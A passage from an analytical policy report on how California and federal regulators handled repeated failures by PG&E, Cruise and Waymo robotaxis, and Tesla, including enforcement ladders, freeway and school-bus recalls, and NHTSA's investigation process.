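The commission can skip steps, but PG&E should normally go through them in order. A receiver must be in charge for at least nine months before concluding that receivership won't work. One trigger for step 3 is weaker than it looks, because Energy Safety must issue a certificate to any company that meets the seven conditions.

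The commission has used only the first step, according to CPUC's *Enhanced Oversight and Enforcement of PG&E*. It placed PG&E in that step in April 2021 for failing to prioritize clearing trees and brush around its most dangerous power lines. At the same meeting, it dropped a vote on ratifying the company's latest safety certification, which stayed in force. Consumer advocates protested that without a vote, they had no decision to challenge in court, Utility Dive reported.

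Three months later, PG&E's equipment started the Dixie Fire, which burned 963,000 acres. In August 2021 the commission began looking into whether to move the company to a higher step, but it never did. It released PG&E from step 1 in December 2022, saying the company had corrected its tree-clearing priorities (CPUC, 2022).

This could count as a success for the ladder, since Ayres and Braithwaite expected most cases to end near the bottom. The commission identified a specific fault and got the company to correct it, though the correction took nearly 20 months. But the record would look the same if the commission had simply been timid.

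### The record since 2022

The auditor asked the Legislature to make certificates depend on whether a utility had substantially carried out its previous plan. By October 2022 the Legislature had not acted, according to the California State Auditor's *Report 2021-117 Recommendation Responses* (2022). Energy Safety's recent certificates to PG&E and three other companies still came with a warning that a certificate doesn't mean a utility has fully complied with its wildfire plan.

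The office has continued to approve PG&E's plans while asking for improvements. Energy Safety (2024) approved an update that November and listed 15 areas in which the company had to show progress. A year later, Energy Safety (2025) found that PG&E had reduced its backlog of repairs while still identifying new problems at the same rate. The steady rate is encouraging, because a company can also shrink its backlog by looking for fewer problems. The office later gave final approval to PG&E's plan for 2026 to 2028. In August 2026, PG&E was still sending it the quarterly progress reports required by law.

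Approvals and reports show that the supervision has continued, but they are weak evidence that the fire risk has fallen. Judging the risk requires knowing how often PG&E's equipment starts fires in comparable weather.

### When nobody else can provide the service

PG&E's dangerous equipment would still be there if the company lost its licence. In June 2021 California's utilities had nearly 40,000 miles of bare power line in areas with a high fire threat, and in 2020 they had strengthened only 1,540 miles. Even if all that work had been in high-threat areas, strengthening the remaining lines at the same pace would take about 26 years. A new operator would therefore inherit most of the risk, along with most of the workforce.

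Shutting off the power can also seriously endanger people who depend on medical equipment at home. Utilities already shut it off on some dry, windy days to prevent fires, and these shutoffs affected more than 3.6 million customers between 2013 and 2021.

Heavy fines can work against safety, because a utility has to borrow money to replace old lines and lenders charge more if a fine puts it close to bankruptcy. In November 2018 the commission compared reforming PG&E to remodelling an aeroplane in mid-flight, according to YubaNet's *PUC Orders PG&E to Implement Recommendations to Improve Its Safety Culture*.

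The commission therefore became more involved in how PG&E was run. Travis Kavulla of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told the commission that it could manage the company's safety programme, set financial incentives for safety, or do both (Kavulla, 2019). Managing a safety programme gives a regulator more influence over daily work, but can also make it partly responsible for the result. An official who has approved a company's plan for several years running may find it harder to say that the plan was never good enough.

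Dependence on PG&E for electricity explains this case better than fear of criticism does. A commission that mainly wanted to keep the company quiet probably would not have imposed a $1.6 billion penalty or publicly discussed breaking it up. The commission was clearly right to keep the electricity on. Its decisions to approve inadequate plans and leave audit violations unpunished are much harder to defend, because stricter decisions would not have cut off anyone's power. The commission could also have appointed its own monitor sooner. Much of the best evidence about PG&E's failures came from a monitor that a criminal court had imposed.

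### AI systems with and without substitutes

Most AI systems are far easier to replace than a power grid. If a city's robotaxis stop running, passengers can drive, take a bus or call a taxi with a human driver. Those alternatives may be less safe, which can be a good reason to let the robotaxis continue. But California could remove Cruise without finding someone to take over its cars. A robotaxi regulator that treats its largest operator as irreplaceable is therefore probably mistaken, at least for now.

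But dependence can grow. For example, software that reads scans for a group of hospitals might miss 12 tumours a year that radiologists would have caught, and fixing it might take a year. When the software is new, the hospitals still have all their radiologists, so suspending it would delay only two cancer diagnoses. Five years later, after the hospitals have let half of their radiologists go, suspending it would delay 40. If a missed tumour and a delayed diagnosis do equal harm, the regulator should suspend the software in the first case and keep it running in the second, even though the fault is the same. The company also has less reason to hurry with the fix once it knows that switching the software off would do too much harm.

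General-purpose models probably fall somewhere in between. A person who uses a chatbot to draft letters can switch to a competitor's in minutes, but a company that has built its customer service around one model may need months to test another. Having several suppliers also helps less if their models share the fault.

Before a failure occurs, a regulator could require the hospitals to keep enough radiologists to cope with a suspension, or to practise working without the software for a day every few months. This would use up some of the money the software saves, but it would be much cheaper than trying to rehire radiologists after the fault appears. It would also make the regulator's threat of suspension credible to the company.

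## What have California's regulators done about robotaxis that fail repeatedly?

In both of California's major robotaxi cases, the company first limited its own service, and the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued an order only after the next serious incident. Cruise halved its fleet in August 2023 and lost its driverless permits two months later. Waymo took its cars off freeways in May 2026 and put them back that summer, and the DMV banned them from freeways in November. The Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which controls paid rides, allowed both companies to expand their services and treated road safety as the DMV's job.

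### Cruise in San Francisco

San Francisco officials were complaining about driverless cars months before the August 2023 vote that let Cruise and Waymo expand. In January, the county's transportation authority asked the CPUC to reject Waymo's request to serve the whole city commercially, citing emergency calls about cars that drove erratically or stopped in traffic for minutes or hours. The authority thought these calls covered only a fraction of the incidents, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Most came late at night, when few people were around to see a stalled car, and many people wouldn't think to call 911 about one.

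The emergency calls mattered because the state had little better information. The rules in force since 2018 didn't require a company with a deployment permit to send the DMV crash reports, although the department received them anyway, and they didn't require anyone to report a car that simply stopped.

Within days of the CPUC's approval, Cruise cars blocked emergency crews and froze at intersections, and one collided with a fire engine. The DMV's only formal powers were to suspend or revoke the company's permit. It chose instead to work with Cruise on a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet.

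Cutting a fleet in half is an odd remedy for a fault that every car shares, because it reduces the benefits and harms equally. If 400 cars prevent 40 injuries a year and cause 10, then 200 cars prevent 20 and cause 5. Whether someone thought the full fleet was worth running or too dangerous, these figures give them no reason to prefer half of it. A cut makes more sense if stalled cars block each other, so that problems grow faster than the number of cars, or if the agency needs time to find out what is wrong, as was probably the case here.

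On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then started moving again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet.

The DMV responded by suspending Cruise's permits to operate commercially and to test without a driver. The Assembly's paper calls this both a revocation and a suspension, but the department called it a suspension in its October 24 announcement. It set no end date and still allowed Cruise to test with a driver at the wheel. Cruise never got the permits back. General Motors, which owned the company, stopped funding the robotaxi service and kept the technology for driver assistance in its own cars.

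### Was the injury or the video decisive?

The DMV said it suspended Cruise mainly because the cars were unsafe for the public and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It accused Cruise of pausing its video of the crash before the part that showed the dragging. Cruise replied at the time that it had shown the department the whole recording. In 2024, Cruise admitted sending federal investigators a false report that omitted the dragging.

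The timing somewhat supports the view that concealment mattered. The department suspended the permits three weeks after the crash, once it had seen the full recording. Earlier, it had issued no formal order despite weeks of blocked fire engines.

But the DMV had stopped a company before without any reported deception. In October 2021, a test car belonging to Pony.ai, another developer, hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds of its driving software shutting down. The DMV quickly took away the company's permit, although Pony.ai had immediately corrected the code. The California State Assembly paper lists Pony.ai and Cruise as the only companies the department had acted against by June 2026. Stopping Pony.ai affected the public much less than stopping Cruise, since the related federal recall covered only three vehicles.

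The dragging alone would have justified stopping Cruise's driverless service for a while, because the software had driven off with a person caught under the car and the rest of the fleet ran much the same software. That is probably enough to explain why the suspension began. The concealment of the video helps explain why it didn't end quickly. A company gets a suspension lifted by explaining what it has fixed, and the DMV now had good reason to doubt Cruise's explanations. General Motors gave up before anyone could learn what evidence the DMV would have accepted.

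The deception also made it less embarrassing for the DMV to reverse its decision. We can't tell from the record whether the DMV was motivated by this or by a genuine worry about relying on a company that had misled it.

### What changed in April 2026

Rules that took effect on April 28, 2026 let the California DMV order the kind of fleet cut that Cruise had agreed to, or restrict a permit by area, road type or hours, without suspending the permit. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises the rules.

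The rules also require companies to report crashes under every kind of permit, and to report each *immobilisation*, when a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to retrieve it or drive it away. The immobilisation report must include how long the car was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of the company's cars stopped at once. Before this, the DMV learned about stalled cars from social media and the news.

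During the power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or longer. The city's dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and were once kept on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor himself eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive.

The new reports might still miss a car that drives smoothly through a closed construction lane, because it hasn't crashed, stopped or necessarily had what the rules call a system failure. A police officer who sees the car can write a notice of noncompliance, but the officer gives it to the company, which has 72 hours to send it to the DMV (24 if the officer marks it as dangerous). The police don't have to send the DMV a copy, and the rules set no penalty for the violation.

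To get a restriction lifted, a company submits data to the California DMV describing how it has dealt with the problem. Once the DMV is satisfied, it must lift the order. The rules don't require a minimum mileage, an independent test or a public hearing. But a company that wants to add a new type of road to its permit must drive at least 25,000 autonomous test miles throughout the intended area and submit an updated safety case. The written requirements are therefore stricter for a company entering freeways for the first time than for one that the DMV has removed from them. The DMV can demand as much evidence as it likes before it lifts a restriction, but a company that wants a quick decision can point out that the rules don't require any particular test.

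A company that objects to an immediate restriction has five days to ask for a hearing. The DMV's director runs the hearing or picks another department official to run it.

### Thirteen cars in closed lanes

Waymo began opening freeway rides to the public in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of what went wrong the following spring.

On April 11, 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned freeway construction zone. Five more did the same on April 19. Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars received information about closures and responded to them.

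On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Their software had failed to recognise the construction zone, or had given more weight to avoiding other hazards. The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again, this time until engineers had found and dealt with the causes. Road workers faced the same danger as before, from cars entering closed areas at speed, but the April measures may have been useless against this version of the fault because they dealt mostly with closures that Waymo could have known about in advance.

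The 13 entries happened on only three days. Several cars can make the same mistake at the same closure because they share their software. Three bad days in about five and a half weeks is therefore a better estimate of how often the fault appears than 13 separate failures. But one missed closure can also send a series of cars towards the same crew.

Waymo's Safety Board, a separate internal body, decided on a recall on June 8. Waymo reported the recall, which covered 3,871 vehicles, to NHTSA on June 12, according to the agency's acknowledgement letter (2026). The company began installing new software on June 16 and returning to freeways on June 25. By June 29, it had updated every car that could drive without a person. Public freeway rides resumed in Phoenix on July 29, with Miami, Los Angeles and the Bay Area to follow, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*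 (2026).

### Who let the cars back?

The public record suggests that Waymo itself set the limits on its freeway driving. In its filing, the company mentions only its own committee and board as setting them. In its letter, NHTSA acknowledges the recall and asks Waymo to check the details, but does not approve the new software.

The DMV's part is less clear. Its spokesman told KQED that "prior restrictions and corrective actions" had followed the May incidents, but didn't specify who had imposed the restrictions. If the DMV had formally restricted the permit, Waymo would have needed to satisfy the department before returning. The department was in a position to intervene. Its rules require a company to send it any federal defect report the day the report is filed, so it should have had Waymo's almost two weeks before the cars went back.

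Waymo's public evidence for returning to freeways was a description of its new software. The cars were supposed to recognise freeway construction zones better, give them more priority over other hazards, and slow down when they might be in one. Remote staff could also do more to help a car that had entered a construction zone. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, Waymo said it would resume freeway driving across its entire service area, including places with construction.

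The recall filing includes no test results. Waymo may well have tested the new software on thousands of simulated closures, but nobody outside the company could judge the results. Waymo can't have learned much from road experience either, because it returned to freeways only nine days after the first updates. In the spring, failures occurred on roughly one day in every two weeks. At that rate, nine days would pass without a failure about half the time even if the update had done nothing, and more often if the cars were driving less on freeways than before.

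The update may still have helped. If the entries in early November were the first since July 29, the cars had gone about 14 weeks without one. At the old rate, there would have been entries on around seven days in that time. But freeway service came back gradually, so the cars had fewer chances to fail. There may also have been earlier entries. The DMV's account of November mentions three cars, while *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) attributes the new recall to 11 entries, a figure no other report confirms.

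### The November order

The DMV found an "imminent hazard" and issued its freeway order on November 11, six days after three cars entered a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. It announced the order only on November 17, in an email reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

Without its new powers, the DMV would have had to suspend Waymo's whole service, ask for another voluntary pause, or do nothing. A full suspension seems very unlikely, given how well the cars compare with human drivers overall. The power to restrict the service therefore probably made the DMV tougher in this case.

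The DMV's freeway restriction applies to Waymo's permits for deployment and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo can apparently still test on freeways with a person at the wheel, which is a sensible way to learn whether a fix works.

This time Waymo can't decide for itself when to return to California's freeways. It must give the DMV enough evidence that its cars recognise road works, emergency vehicles and other unusual situations and handle them safely, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). The condition is broader than the fault that led to the order, but there is no published standard for what counts as enough evidence. A useful standard would include the closures the cars have already got wrong. Waymo could replay each one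 with the new software, then drive through real closures, at night and in heavy traffic, with a test driver ready to brake. The DMV could publish the results with its decision.

Waymo also stopped freeway driving elsewhere. It had allowed freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

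On November 19, Waymo filed two more recalls. One covers cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it, a problem Waymo was still working to fix. The other covers intersections where a person directs traffic. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions and then something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo had already finished the update for the second recall on November 6, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

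### Why the city service kept running

Waymo's cars continued to carry passengers on ordinary streets throughout. FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports that when the company paused freeway driving in May, it said its cars passed through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. At that rate, the cars entered a closed freeway lane about once every 29,000 passages during the five and a half weeks of the spring failures. But most of those passages were presumably on city streets, where the cars weren't having this problem. The figure is therefore some evidence that the city service could safely continue, but almost no evidence about whether freeway driving was safe.

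Speed is a better reason for treating freeway driving differently from the rest of the service. A car travelling at 65 miles per hour has nearly seven times the kinetic energy of the same car at 25, and much less time to correct a mistake. The DMV's finding specifically concerned freeway operations, and the company's general crash record supports letting the rest of the service continue.

Waymo also had problems outside freeways. The recall over manual traffic control concerned intersections, and its cars have repeatedly passed stopped school buses. The DMV can suspend vehicles under an open federal recall, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the November recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. Because no remedy was ready for the freeway fault, the department could legally have suspended every Waymo car in California.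 It was right not to, because the cars were already off the freeways, and a suspension would have removed a large and fairly safe service without preventing any further entries into closed freeway lanes.

### The letter that approved Waymo's expansion

On August 14, 2026, between the return to freeways and the November ban, the CPUC's staff approved paid driverless Waymo rides across a much larger part of California. Waymo had been restricted to the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and, mainly, the city of Los Angeles, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). The approval also covered a new vehicle, the Ojai.

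The California Public Utilities Commission's letter does not mention the 13 entries into closed lanes, the pause or the June recall. Under the commission's procedure, staff had to decide only whether Waymo's updated *passenger safety plan* met existing requirements. Such a plan explains how a company will look after the people in its cars, for example by helping them find the right vehicle or reach a human by phone. Waymo's update included a way for riders to sound the car's horn and a screen prompt for requesting urgent help.

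The staff did examine some parts of the application closely. They took more than six months to review it, compared with about six weeks for Waymo's Los Angeles expansion in 2024. In May they asked for more information about children riding alone and about keeping riders safe during major disruptions such as a power cut, and Waymo answered on May 15. On May 18 the staff opened a new ten-day protest period, and the same day seven Waymo cars drove into closed lanes in the Bay Area. The protest period had ended by the time Waymo reported the recall in June.

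A protest about the freeway failures would probably have failed anyway. The rules allow objections on six grounds, such as an error in the company's data or a conflict with the law, and exclude policy objections to anything that commission orders already permit. The San Diego transit agency's objections all failed this test, including its argument that local governments should have a say. The staff left road safety to the DMV and referred policy questions to a separate proceeding on rules for the whole industry. Local control can reasonably be discussed there, but an industry-wide proceeding is a poor place to judge a single company's record.

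The staff could perhaps have gone further within their own rules. A passenger safety plan must describe how the company will minimise risks to passengers in a driverless car. Driving at speed through a construction site puts passengers at risk too, so passenger safety and road safety overlap.

The DMV had approved the larger area on November 21, 2025, nearly nine months before the CPUC's letter and more than four before the first reported entry. The sequence of decisions shows how the service could grow without anyone reconsidering that approval:

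| Date | Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| November 21, 2025 | Larger driverless area in California | DMV |
| April 2026 | Freeway limits after six entries in Phoenix | Waymo |
| May 19, 2026 | Freeway limits after seven entries in the Bay Area | Waymo |
| June 8, 2026 | Recall | Waymo |
| June 25, 2026 | Return to freeways begins | Waymo |
| August 14, 2026 | Paid rides in the larger area | CPUC staff |
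| November 11, 2026 | Ban on California freeways | DMV |

The DMV approved the area before the failures happened. The CPUC's staff later approved paid rides there, treating the failures as another agency's responsibility. NHTSA received the recall, but it doesn't decide which cities a company may serve. No official had to decide whether a company that had just recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles for entering construction zones should be expanding that summer, though a San Diego resident might reasonably have asked.

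An agency looking at the whole record might have approved robotaxis on San Diego's city streets, where they would probably have prevented injuries. It could also have kept them off freeways until it had seen test results. Because oversight was divided, regulators missed the chance to impose that condition in August, three months before the DMV did.

### The case for dividing the work

There are good reasons to keep the CPUC out of vehicle engineering. The DMV reviews safety cases and can consult outside experts. If the CPUC repeated that review, it would need the same expertise, and a company could receive contradictory instructions about the same software.

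Limiting the grounds for refusing a permit also makes it harder for competitors to block one. Both protests against Waymo's 2026 application came from organizations with an interest in taxis. San Diego's transit agency regulates taxis, and its taxicab committee argued that driverless service would put drivers out of work. If staff could refuse a permit for any reason that seemed relevant, every expansion would become a dispute over taxi drivers' incomes. The commission has also declined to give cities a veto. Waymo argued that a veto would create a patchwork of local regulations.

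Putting everything in one agency also doesn't guarantee that the agency will use what it knows. The FAA's analysis predicted more fatal 737 MAX crashes without a software fix, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying. In California, the DMV was able to restrict Waymo in November without waiting for the CPUC to agree.

A small change would keep most of these advantages. Before the CPUC authorises paid rides in a new area, it could ask the DMV to confirm in writing that its approval still stands, given any recalls and serious incidents since it was granted. The DMV would still judge safety, so the commission's staff wouldn't need to understand the software, but someone at the DMV would have to review the latest failures and sign the confirmation.

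### Texas and Arizona

California's regulators have more control over a company before it starts operating than regulators in Arizona or Texas do. In Arizona, a company certifies to the state's transportation department that its cars can obey traffic law and stop safely when something fails, and it gives the police a plan for dealing with the cars. The state can still intervene, as it did in March 2018, when the governor suspended Uber's testing after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe.

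Texas had no state permit for driverless vehicles until it passed a law in 2025. Commercial operators now need an authorisation from the state's motor vehicle department, which grants it based largely on their own statements about their vehicles. The department can suspend or revoke the authorisation if it finds the vehicles endanger the public.

California's freeway order has no force in either state. Potter writes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo nevertheless stopped freeway rides in all of its markets. Waymo therefore chose to pause them in Phoenix, where the first six cars drove past the closure signs, and California's order doesn't prevent the company from resuming them there before it has satisfied the DMV.

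## Why can a recalled vehicle stay on the road?

A recalled vehicle can stay on the road because a recall obliges the manufacturer to remedy a defect but doesn't oblige anyone to stop driving in the meantime. With software, the manufacturer may have finished the remedy before it files the recall, in which case the filing doesn't change how the cars drive. Waymo filed a recall of this kind in December 2025, after its cars had driven past stopped school buses. The cars continued to pass stopped school buses, and eleven months later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked.

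### From complaint to recall

Because American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, NHTSA usually learns about a defect only after the vehicles are on the road. Manufacturers must tell the agency about any defect that poses an unreasonable risk, and most recalls happen without a formal investigation. In 2019 the agency received 75,267 complaints and oversaw 966 recalls but opened only 88 investigations, according to NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020). Manufacturers often agreed to a recall after informal discussions. Reaching an agreement this way is much quicker than proving a defect in court, but it requires manufacturers to be willing to talk and largely leaves them to design the remedy.

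NHTSA decides what to investigate by scoring each possible defect on how often it occurs, how severe it is and how easily a driver could detect it, as the law firm Honigman explains in *Part I Navigating NHTSA*. The Transportation Department's inspector general audited this work in *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023) and found that 41% of the records had no priority score. The table compares how long the audited investigations from 2018 and 2019 had been open with the targets in NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*.

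| Type of investigation | What NHTSA wants to know | Current target | Average time open in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect petition | Whether a request from the public deserves an investigation | 4 months | 11 months |
| Preliminary evaluation | Whether there may be a safety defect | 8 months | 20 months |
| Engineering analysis | How widespread and dangerous the problem is | 18 months | 33 months |
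| Recall query | Whether a recall covered enough vehicles and the remedy worked | 8 months | 16 months |

The true averages were longer, because 11 of the 27 investigations were still open during the audit. All but one had missed NHTSA's targets at the time, which allowed 120 days for a preliminary evaluation or a recall query. NHTSA now allows about twice as long. Even the old targets were slow for a robotaxi fleet, where one software update can introduce a fault and another can remove it a few weeks later.

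The system also relies heavily on vehicle owners, who file most of the complaints. Waymo owns all its cars, so the people most likely to notice a fault are passengers and bystanders, who may not know that NHTSA takes complaints. The agency opened its first investigation into how Waymo's cars behave around school buses because of a single media report.

### The school-bus fault

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign on an arm, and other drivers must generally stop and wait. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped beside such a bus, then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off, and past the extended arm. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on October 17 (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and the agency thought it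 very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

Waymo's engineers found the cause that month. The cars had long been designed not to block priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how they predicted what other road users would do. A car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could now classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the older feature had not caused this behaviour until the new release. Testing either the older feature or the new prediction software alone might well have missed the fault.

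On November 5, Waymo began installing a fix and wrote to the Austin school district in Texas that software updates were in place to resolve the problem. It finished the installation on November 17. The district disagreed that the problem was resolved. It had documented 19 violations, five of them after Waymo's letter, according to TTNews' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. In one, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. Some of the five cars may not have had the update yet, since Waymo was still installing it, but school bus drivers could not tell which cars had it.

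The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school. On November 24, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, emailed the company (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025) to ask whether it had stopped driving at those times or planned to, and whether it would file a recall for its fix, but she didn't ask it to stop. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) followed on December 3, with a long list of questions and a warning that failing to answer could cost $27,874 a day.

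Two days later, Waymo said it would file a voluntary recall but would not suspend service around schools. It believed the update had already made its cars better than human drivers at stopping for school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*.

The recall, filed on December 10, covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the update, so Waymo had nothing left to do. In most recalls, some owners never take their cars in for repair, a problem that NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* discusses at length. Waymo updated its whole fleet in 12 days, but that doesn't show that the update worked.

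A recall can also come before the remedy. In spring 2026 Waymo recalled its software because cars might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. It had no permanent fix, so it tightened its limits on driving in bad weather and updated its maps. NHTSA (2026) recorded these changes as an interim remedy and asked Waymo to describe the final one later. The cars kept running under Waymo's own limits, as they did on ordinary streets during the freeway recalls.

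### Should Waymo have stopped at school hours?

Waymo was right to compare its cars with human drivers, who often illegally pass stopped school buses. On the morning of January 12, 2026, six vehicles passed one Austin school bus while it was picking up children, and five of them had human drivers, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

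The sixth was an empty Waymo car, which had been the first vehicle to stop. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on with the bus's stop arms still out. The November update stopped cars from determining on their own that they were in a bus's way, but it could not correct a wrong answer from a person. A child crossing the road faced the same failure as before from a new cause, and a company that checked only for the old cause could honestly report that it had fixed the fault.

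If Waymo was right about human drivers, clearing its cars from Austin at school hours could have made the roads slightly more dangerous for children. The company also says that it has 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do. (Its cars aren't harmless near schools. On January 23 one struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA (2026) opened a separate investigation, and Waymo reported minor injuries.)

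But the company's recall filing contains no figures to support the comparison, only a statement that Waymo's Safety Board had reviewed how often human drivers pass school buses. To check the claim, an outsider would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars had met and how many they had passed. NHTSA asked for both numbers in December.

Even if the claim was true, Waymo had options between driving as usual and leaving the streets. It could have made every car wait until the bus had driven away, whatever the software or the remote assistant concluded, or required a second assistant to confirm before a car moved. Either rule would have delayed passengers by a minute or two on a few trips. Refusing to suspend service during school hours was defensible if the cars really were better than human drivers, but that didn't justify going without a less disruptive precaution while the evidence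 was still being gathered. In its email, NHTSA asked about suspending service and fixing the software, but not about interim precautions like these.

### Did the remedy work?

The violations continued after the recall. Education Week (2026) reported in January that Austin had documented 23 violations and that the NTSB had opened its own investigation on January 23. One of the violations involved a bus on a route for children with special needs. The NTSB intends to recommend ways to prevent such incidents.

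On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the remedy was adequate and what had caused the later incidents. The agency wrote that "a majority of the incidents" identified in its earlier investigation "occurred after the November 17, 2025 remedy date". It closed that investigation after nearly 13 months and replaced it with the query. If the query takes as long as the average one in the audit, it will end in March 2028.

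A recall query is an inquiry into whether a remedy worked, so opening one does not establish that the remedy failed. Waymo replied that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The article also reports that NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential.

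Without the total and the dates, "a majority" does not show how well the fix worked. Suppose there were 40 incidents, 15 before the fix and 25 after it. The faulty release had been in wide use for about nine weeks, so the cars were passing 1.7 buses a week. Roughly 36 school weeks then passed between the fix and the recall query. If the 25 later incidents were spread evenly over those weeks, the rate fell to 0.7 a week, and the remedy prevented more than half of the violations. But if all 25 happened by the end of March, within about 15 school weeks, the rate over that period was still 1.7. In that case the November update did not lower the rate overall, and whatever did lower it came later.

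More driving can also raise the count without making the cars worse, but fleet growth explains little of the majority unless each car drove much further. Waymo's fleet has grown since the December recall, but the recall query covers only cars with the company's fifth-generation system, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026), and there were slightly fewer of those than in the original recall.

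The absence of citations since March is encouraging, but it doesn't show that there were no violations. The police can write a citation only if somebody sees the violation or a camera on the bus records it. Waymo found the first incident on its list through internal monitoring, and nobody had issued a citation for it. Schools were also closed for much of the summer. Waymo's case would be far more convincing if the company published how many stopped buses its cars had met since March and what the cars did.

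### Tesla's driver-assistance systems

Tesla's recalls are harder to judge because a person is supposed to be supervising the car. In December 2023, the company recalled about two million vehicles for a software update to strengthen the warnings in Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to pay attention. The following April, NHTSA opened a recall query because cars with the update were still crashing. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily turn that part off again.

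NHTSA has since investigated Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that also requires supervision. The agency opened one investigation in October 2024 after crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. It opened another a year later after reports that cars had run red lights and broken other traffic laws.

A warning prevents a crash only if the driver responds to it, so Tesla's update could work as designed and still prevent few crashes. Tesla can also blame the driver after a crash. Waymo could have parked its Austin fleet on school mornings, but no one can do the same with two million privately owned cars. A federal agency therefore has more excuse for leaving recalled Teslas in use than for leaving a centrally controlled fleet unrestricted, even if Tesla's failures do more harm in total.

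### Why NHTSA did not go further

The burden of proof is probably a major reason recalled vehicles can stay on the road. Because Waymo filed a voluntary recall, NHTSA did not have to prove a defect, but it also got the remedy Waymo had already chosen and installed. To get more, the agency has to gather evidence that this remedy was inadequate. A company can therefore keep operating through two investigations, one into the defect and another into the fix, without ever resisting an order, and NHTSA has no operating permit that it could restrict in the meantime.

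A shortage of staff is only a partial explanation. According to the inspector general, NHTSA's defects office grew from 54 employees in 2016 to 88 in 2021, but the number of investigations it opened fell slightly, from an average of 18 preliminary evaluations and five engineering analyses a year in 2015–2017 to 17 and four in 2018–2021. Staff said that a surge in correspondence had overwhelmed them.

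In 2025 the agency lost employees in the federal government's job cuts, including some from its small automated driving team. Judging by its case numbers, it had opened nine preliminary evaluations and seven engineering analyses by mid-November 2026, only slightly slower than its earlier pace. These counts don't show whether the people who understood driving software had left. Their expertise matters more in an investigation of Waymo than in one of a mechanical defect such as loose bolts.

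NHTSA may also assume that an update works until complaints suggest otherwise. In September 2024 Ford recalled some Maverick pickup trucks to install new software because the image from the rear-view camera could freeze. NHTSA opened a recall query only in October 2026, after five owners had complained that the image still froze. It opened Waymo's query after 11 months, less than half that time. One comparison is limited evidence, but it suggests that NHTSA did not give Waymo special treatment.

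The best evidence for something closer to capture is in the audit, where NHTSA's staff and managers gave "prioritizing cooperative working relationships with manufacturers" as one reason for missing their targets. A captured agency would behave this way, but so would an honest one that gets about ten recalls by persuasion for every investigation it opens and depends on manufacturers for most of its data. NHTSA was also willing to say publicly that most of the incidents came after Waymo's fix, which was awkward for the company.

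Researchers could do more to separate these explanations. With Damavandi and Astvansh's (2024) open database of NHTSA investigations, they could compare how long the agency waits to question remedies that have drawn similar numbers of complaints. Longer waits for software remedies than for mechanical ones would suggest that the agency trusts updates too much, while longer waits for companies that lobby heavily or hire its former officials would suggest industry influence.

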